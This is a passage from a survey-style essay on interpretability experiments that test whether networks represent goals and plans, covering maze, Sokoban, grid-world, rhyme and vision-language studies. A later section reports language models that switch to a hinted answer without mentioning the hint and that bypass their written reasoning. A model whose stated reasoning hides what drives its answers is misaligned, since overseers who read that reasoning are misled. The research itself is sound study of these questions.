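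To tell a change of goal from a change of belief, we would need an agent that can pursue at least two things. Suppose a mouse in a maze may be after either cheese or a key. A pattern that means "get the key" should send the mouse to the key wherever the key is, while one that means "the cheese is here" should send it to one particular square, and only when it is after cheese. The edit to channel 55 attracts the mouse to a particular square, so it looks more like a change of belief.

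The maze network has a second destination, the top right corner, and Mini and colleagues also made a vector for it. They took the activations from a maze whose open squares reached higher into the corner and subtracted the original maze's activations. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. This comes closer to switching goals, but the two mazes differ in what the mouse can see, so this vector too may carry information about the maze.

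Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such questions have objective answers. They also use the example of a mouse and cheese, asking whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and whether it wants cheese at all if it would take it only with olives. They argue that we have no general way to tell a goal with certain conditions from a goal with one more condition, and that looking inside the network doesn't solve this problem.

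They are right that an experiment can only separate descriptions that predict different behavior in the situations it includes. This limits how precisely a researcher can name the goal, but she can still ask whether a given representation steers the output toward one of the outcomes she has separated. Editing the network can also provide evidence that observing its behavior can't. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the mouse's behavior there can't show whether it wants cheese. Mini and colleagues could still redirect the mouse in such mazes, which shows that the network uses a target location even when there is no cheese.

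An agent with several goals may have no goal representation to swap. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for one in a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game where players gather resources, fight monsters and make tools. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals equally well from its activations and from the raw game state, since the surroundings and inventory usually show what is worth doing next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

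Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent to do one thing, such as hunting cows, and transplanted a small share of the changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough for the original to match the specialized copy. The researcher interprets this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of a general reasoning process that could be aimed at any goal. If that is right, the agent may respond sensibly to its situation without a goal representation that steers it. The probes were linear, though, so they could have missed a goal encoded nonlinearly.

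### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers with memory, each laid out like the board, and runs through them all three times before every move.

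They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the activations at each square. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto the square later in the game, and from which direction. The other predicted whether a box would be pushed off the square, and which way. Across the whole board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the network was still working on its plan.

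In some examples, the decoded plan first followed a short, blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. This is the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. It is suggestive, but it comes from selected examples.

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the network did. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. In one set of levels, the routes led the player to the part of the board with the boxes, and in the other they led a box to its target. Each set had 25 designs, which they reflected and rotated to make 200 levels.

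The edit had two parts. On squares of the short route, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never", meaning that the player or box won't go that way. At the start of the long route, they added the direction of its first move. They stopped adding the second part once the player or box had made that move. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size:

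| Layer | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 98.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. Bush and colleagues also tested five sets of random directions, which succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since success rates can't be negative, at least one set must have succeeded on roughly 70% of the levels or more. There are only two routes, so any disruption that keeps the network off the short one may send it along the long one, just as a disrupted corridor agent may happen to choose the right door. The result for boxes in the final layer is better evidence, because random directions succeeded only 4.1% of the time,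 with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The edits also gave only the first move of the long route, so the network had to find the rest and fit it to that level's walls and boxes. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded after the edit follows the long route.

However, these edits changed only the network's plan, not its goal, which was still to put every box on a target. The edits also contained information about the level, because the researchers looked at the board to decide which squares to block and which first move to add. A plan is more like the chosen door than like "room A", so these experiments test the last part of the route from the goal to the action.

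### How the network makes its plan

The earlier part of that route is the subject of Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied another Sokoban network of the same design, from a different training run, and worked out much of its algorithm from its weights. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, and 59 of them carry plans. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that if a box is there, it will be pushed right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. The network makes a plan in roughly this way:

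1. The first weights detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of path at both. The pieces that begin at a target run backward, along squares from which a box could reach it.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each piece by one square at a time. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
3. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path from growing into or past them.
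4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few squares. Another path can then grow from an earlier turn.
5. Where two directions are possible at the same square, the channels for them suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.
6. The plan for the boxes passes to channels for the player's own movement. Other channels pick out the next move, and the final layers carry it out.

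Some path channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square and then another box down across the same square. When the first push is over, the plan for the second push moves from the long-term channel to the short-term channel.

*Interpreting learned search* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls the kernels a transition model, meaning a model of how each move changes the board. The published abstract calls them part of such a model. The published wording seems right, because the kernels encode how a path continues from square to square, but the network treats each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a move.

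Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervention. For backtracking, they found moments in 512 levels when a planned square faded after a neighboring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive stopped the planned square from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions. In one level they examined closely, the edited network planned a path through a wall. To test step 5, they removed the weights between the channels for two directions in a level with two equally good paths, and both paths stayed in the plan.

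They also edited channels to make the network choose a different next move, using 10,000 moments from ordinary levels:

| Edited channels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Player paths | 53.2% |

The channels that hold the next move have the highest success rates, but they come just before the output and carry a choice the network has already made. Editing them is like overwriting "left" with "right" in the corridor agent's last layer, which would work equally well in an agent that primes. Editing the box-path channels succeeds less often but is more informative, because we know how the network builds those paths from the targets and the walls. The success rate for the player-path channels is low partly because they matter only when the player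 isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

The network's results on larger levels are evidence against memorization. It trained on 10 × 10 boards, yet it solved a simple zigzag level at sizes up to 15 × 15. It failed on larger boards because the activations faded as the path grew longer. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights in the few kernels that carry activations forward by 1.2, and the network then solved the zigzag up to 25 × 25 and another level up to 40 × 40. A table of memorized layouts would not include boards this large, and strengthening a few kernels probably would not make it work on them.

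The mechanism also answers a question of the kind that Rajcic and Søgaard raise, whether the network's goal is to solve levels or to solve them in few moves. Training penalized every step, and the network usually chooses short paths. To test why, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares from the target, the network completed both and kept the longer one, because that path reached the target in a straight line and so had a higher activation there. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. It normally chooses short paths because they connect first, so the path channels don't need to represent length.

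Taufeeque and colleagues left much of the network unexplained. They could not label 21 of the channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the player by a single square changes the plan for no apparent reason. They analyzed only one network, though they expect other networks of this design to have learned the same algorithm.

### Which signs of steering these studies found

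The philosophers' accounts suggested changing the goal, changing the situation, and disturbing the agent to see whether it corrects itself. These studies cover the three unevenly:

| Study | Changing the goal | Changing the situation | Recovery from disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Partly: the target moves, but the edit may change a belief | Yes, with different walls | Little evidence |
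| Bush and colleagues | No: the edits change the plan | Yes, though the researchers fitted each edit to its level | Examples of changing plans |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | No: the task is always the same | Yes, with a mechanism that explains how | A mechanism for leaving dead ends and updating the plan after each move |

The maze study comes closest to the calculation for the corridor, because it varied the target and the walls separately and the mouse's moves depended on both. But if the channels hold a belief, the target and the walls are both parts of the situation, and the goal of reaching the cheese never changed. The scores for the hand-made edits also cover only moves along the direct path, so they don't show whether a mouse that had strayed would turn back toward the new target, as we would expect from Frankfurt's idea of guidance.

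Together, the two Sokoban studies cover most of the steps from targets to moves. Taufeeque and colleagues show how the locations of boxes, targets and walls shape the plan, and both teams show that changing the plan changes the moves. Combining these results assumes that the two networks work in the same way, which is likely given their shared design and task. The Sokoban work is therefore the strongest evidence here that a network selects actions to suit its situation. It is much weaker evidence that a *goal representation* steers that selection, because the network has only one goal, which may exist only in how the weights treat targets. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible in this environment.

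Researchers could still change where the network represents the targets without moving them on the board. They would copy the activations that mark targets in one level, insert them while the network plays a level with different walls, and check whether it pushes the boxes to the new locations by routes that fit the current walls. They would have to overwrite every copy of the targets' locations, because both the image and several channels supply them. Even then, a skeptic could call the result a change of belief about where the targets are rather than a change of goal. To address this objection, researchers could train a network on two tasks, such as pushing boxes onto targets in some games and into corners in others, with a signal at the start indicating which task applies. They could then insert the representation of one task into games of the other, on boards where the two tasks require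 different pushes, and repeat the swap on boards where the correct pushes are reversed.

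## Goals and plans inside language-model agents

Changing the prompt gives a language model a new goal without special training. But a goal given as text is hard to isolate. The instruction stays in the prompt, where attention heads at any later token can attend to it, so overwriting one internal goal representation leaves many other routes from the instruction to the output intact. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and the goal can affect the action through that text too.

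### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. In each prompt, they gave the model a whole grid as text, including the walls, the agent and the goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in words and then named one move. It did about equally well when they reflected or rotated the grid or swapped the start with the goal. We would expect this if the goal steers the moves, but it is evidence only about the network as a whole.

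The model also handled grids where it first had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Non-optimal moves were rare, and some would probably have gone toward the key by chance. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key's effect is much like priming, because the key attracts the agent whether or not a door blocks the way. The prompt may also contribute, since it includes a fairly detailed explanation of how keys and doors work.

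The researchers then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt and from the end of the reasoning. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural-network probe labeled 75.7% of the squares correctly before reasoning, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural-network probe's best guess for the goal's location was less than two steps off on average. After reasoning, its overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (chance is 25%). The earlier activations were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, although the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

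Arghal and colleagues interpret this as reasoning shifting the model's representations from the map toward the next move. That is plausible, but decoding does not test causation. The map may fade from these activations because the reasoning text already contains the information the model needs, and the next move may be easy to decode because it has just appeared in that text.

They also ran a preliminary causal test, patching activations between two grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal square, so that different moves were best. The mediator was the activations over the grid text, over only the changed squares, or at the end of the prompt or the reasoning. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but patching all layers at once did, either over the grid text or just before the move. In 144 control runs, they patched between grids with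 the same best move, and the model's move never changed.

Neither result locates a goal representation. Replacing every layer over the grid text is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the move may only insert a move that was already chosen. The single-layer patches left the original positions available at other layers and in any reasoning the model had already written. As with the maze-solving mouse, moving the goal square changes the model's information about the grid but not its goal of reaching that square.

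### When an agent does not act on what it represents

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. They wanted to know whether its bad moves come from wrong beliefs about the grid or from a failure to act on correct ones. They used probes to estimate how likely the model takes each state s to be, and they inferred from its moves how much it values each state, g(s). If T(s, a) is the state that follows from action a, then

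belief–action gap = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where E averages over the states the model may think it is in. The gap is zero if no other move would have had a higher expected value.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer. Reasoning therefore seems to make the moves more consistent with the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. However, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, so the gap figures rest on a weak estimate of the model's values. In three other cases, the model chose a blocked direction but correctly reported that it was blocked when asked in a separate run. Those reports may have drawn on information that the original decision never used.

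To follow a decision as it formed, they cut the reasoning off at many points and forced an immediate answer. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. From the last 12 tokens before each cut, a readout predicted how settled the choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.771. A baseline that knew only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644. The researchers then tried to change the move by editing the activations of those 12 tokens, or by adding text:

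| Intervention | Cases redirected to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few dimensions with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing all the activations of the 12 tokens | 20.8% |
| Appending a sentence that calls that move correct | 62.5% to 100% |

The last figure depends on how confident the model already was. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

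Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the activations have no causal role. They tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces, and nobody has found a direction that reliably controls this model's moves, so they could not check that their method can work at all. The edits also tried to change which move the model chose, while the readout predicts how settled the choice is. A closer test would try to make the choice more or less settled. Finally, the reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, so the model could largely bypass the edits by using the prompt and nearly all of its earlier reasoning.

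The researchers also joined the prompt from one decision to the beginning of the reasoning from another. The model then gave the other decision's move an average probability of about 60% to 67%, and the move that went with its own prompt 13% to 17%. In a control where both decisions called for the same move, the model nearly always kept to that move when most of the reasoning was present. Transplanting the first 10% of the reasoning worked about as well as transplanting 90%. The reasoning usually doesn't mention a candidate move until about 30% of the way through, and the early part mostly describes the grid, so the transplant probably worked largely by giving the model a false description of where it was. The experiment shows that the reasoning text affects the move, but it doesn't show that the text carries the goal.

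### Planned rhymes

Other interventions have redirected what a language model does several words later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They used a substitute network that breaks the model's computation into features, many of which people can interpret. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

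Without intervention, the model ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that when they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" but no longer rhymed. The mediator is the set of word features at the line break, and the contrast is between one planned word and another. As a control, the researchers made the same edit at other tokens, and it had no effect.

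The model changed the earlier words in the line to fit the new ending, which looks like steering. If the feature only primed its word, we would expect the same line with a different last word. The feature could also raise the score of "green" directly at the end of the line, and this experiment doesn't separate that direct effect from the effect through the earlier words. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the original middle of the line and checking whether the last word still changes. The inserted features might also be stronger than any that occur naturally, which would bring the risks of off-distribution edits.

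A planned word, like an edited route in Sokoban, is a plan rather than a goal. The model's goal was presumably a line that makes sense and rhymes, and it carried out the plan for "green" even though the result didn't rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) comes a little closer to changing the goal. It describes the Claude study as qualitative and tests a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Adding the average difference in activations between two groups of prompts changed both the rhyme, for example to "-ight", and the way the models prepared for it. Many words rhyme with "-ight", so the model still had to choose one that suited the line. But the average difference can include information about more than the rhyme, and some of that may reach the output by a side channel.

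### Choosing what to describe next

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest separation of goal and situation in a language model. The study used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

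They patched activations from a run with a different image, where the question asked about the heart. They chose the images so that every kind of information a patch might carry led to a different letter. If the patch carried the finished answer, the model would give the other run's letter. If it carried only the request for a heart, the model would find the heart in its own image and read the letter there. The patches in the table all apply at the word that names the shape:

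| What they patched | Predicted answer, always a letter from the model's own image | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 heads | The letter at the position chosen in the other run | 85.9% |
| Queries of 8 heads | The letter inside the heart | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | The letter at the position of the star in the other image | 83.1% |

As a control, they patched the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers, which produced the first result in at most 0.1% of cases. They had selected the heads using different examples from those used to calculate these figures.

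Patching the queries is close to replacing room A with room B while keeping the map, and patching the image keys is close to changing the map while keeping the room. In both cases, the model combined the new information with the old and found the right panel. Priming can't explain this, because the letters vary from image to image, so "heart" isn't tied to any one letter. The request is a modest goal, since the model only has to find something and read it out, but these results are good evidence that the request steers the answer.

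When several panels match, the model has to list all their letters, so it must track its progress. It could store the number of letters it has written, the panels they came from, or its position along the strip. To find out which, Gandikota and colleagues took an activation from a run that had just written the letters from panels 2 and 4. They inserted it at the start of a run with matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. A stored count of two would make the model skip two matches and write the letter from panel 3, while a stored list of panels 2 and 4 would make it write the letter from panel 1. In 98.4% of cases, the model wrote the letter from panel 6, the first match after panel 4, so it stores a position, which the researchers call a cursor.

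The model then usually selects the nearest unwritten panel to the right of the cursor. If none remains there, it goes back. The researchers identified the inputs and outputs of this selection, but they traced it only to layers 20 to 25 and found no small set of heads responsible for it.

A group of 32 "gaze heads" attends to the chosen panel and reads its letter just before the answer. When the researchers blocked these heads from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape's name and the answer had also read the letter. Blocking this backup route as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

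### Written reasoning as a mediator

Transplanting text shows that written reasoning can change an answer, but not how much of a prompt's effect normally passes through that reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They measured the natural direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model had written without it, and the pure indirect effect by leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning it had led to. Each effect is the resulting change in the probability of the hinted answer.

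The mediator is the whole written reasoning, and the contrast is the question with or without the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was hidden in metadata that revealed the answer. The indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested answer, as they had marked the correct answers in earlier examples. How much a model bypasses its written reasoning therefore depends on the hint, even for the same model and questions.

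These two effects leave out the interaction, so the reasoning's share of the total effect could again differ if the researchers removed the hinted reasoning from the hinted run instead of adding it to the original run. If the reasoning ends by stating an answer, swapping in the whole reasoning can also change the model's answer just because the model copies the stated one, as if someone had inserted "left" into the corridor agent's last layer. Cutting the reasoning off before it names an answer would help rule this out.

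The bypass index in *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) can mislead in a different way. The paper compares how much performance drops when researchers patch the reasoning tokens with how much it drops when they patch control tokens. It divides the difference between the drops by their sum, then subtracts the result from one to get the bypass. For example, drops of 0.4 and 0.1 give a bypass of 40%. If both drops are tiny, the formula sets the bypass to 100%, even though neither patch had much effect.

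### Changing a single step

Copying is less of a problem when researchers change one step in the middle of the reasoning and can calculate which answer should follow. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-4B lists of facts about made-up names and asked it questions that took two to six lookups to answer. The model wrote down the result of each lookup. The mediator was the activations at one written result, and the contrast was a run in which one changed fact led to a different name at that step. The prompt contained the facts needed to continue from either name.

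Patching those activations produced the predicted new answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patches at a random position. The model must have combined the new name with facts in the unchanged prompt, so the written step helped determine the answer. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six.

When the researchers instead changed the name in the text, the larger model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the model relies on its reasoning. But patching may understate it, because the original name is still in the text and later tokens can attend to it in the layers before the patch. The true figure could lie between the two.

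Models are less consistent when the prompt offers another way to reach the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in checklists, queries or program traces that determine the final decision. They then edited these, left the original input unchanged, and checked whether the decision changed to match. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their checklists in about 72% of cases on average, but agreed both before and after the edit in only 49%. When the largest model predicted the output of a short program, which it could still read and work through itself, agreement fell from 74% to 16%.

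The gap largely disappeared when the models passed the edited checklist or trace to a tool that computed the decision. The tool has access only to what the model passes to it, so this blocks much of the bypass. The tool also does a calculation that the model might have got wrong.

Ignoring an edited step isn't necessarily a fault. If someone inserts an error into a program trace and the model checks the program and gives the correct output, it has recovered from a disturbance, as Frankfurt's driver would. Low agreement between the answer and the edited trace shows that the trace doesn't control the answer, but the goal of getting the program right may still be steering it.

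For the corridor agent, a better edit would change the room named in the reasoning and end the edited text before it mentions a door. Suppose the instruction names room A, but the reasoning begins "I need to reach room B". If the agent goes to room B on both maps, the written goal steers its answer. If it goes to room A on both, the instruction affects the answer without going through the edited text. If it gives the same answer however the rooms are arranged, the text may be priming a direction. As before, the test would be better with more than two doors.
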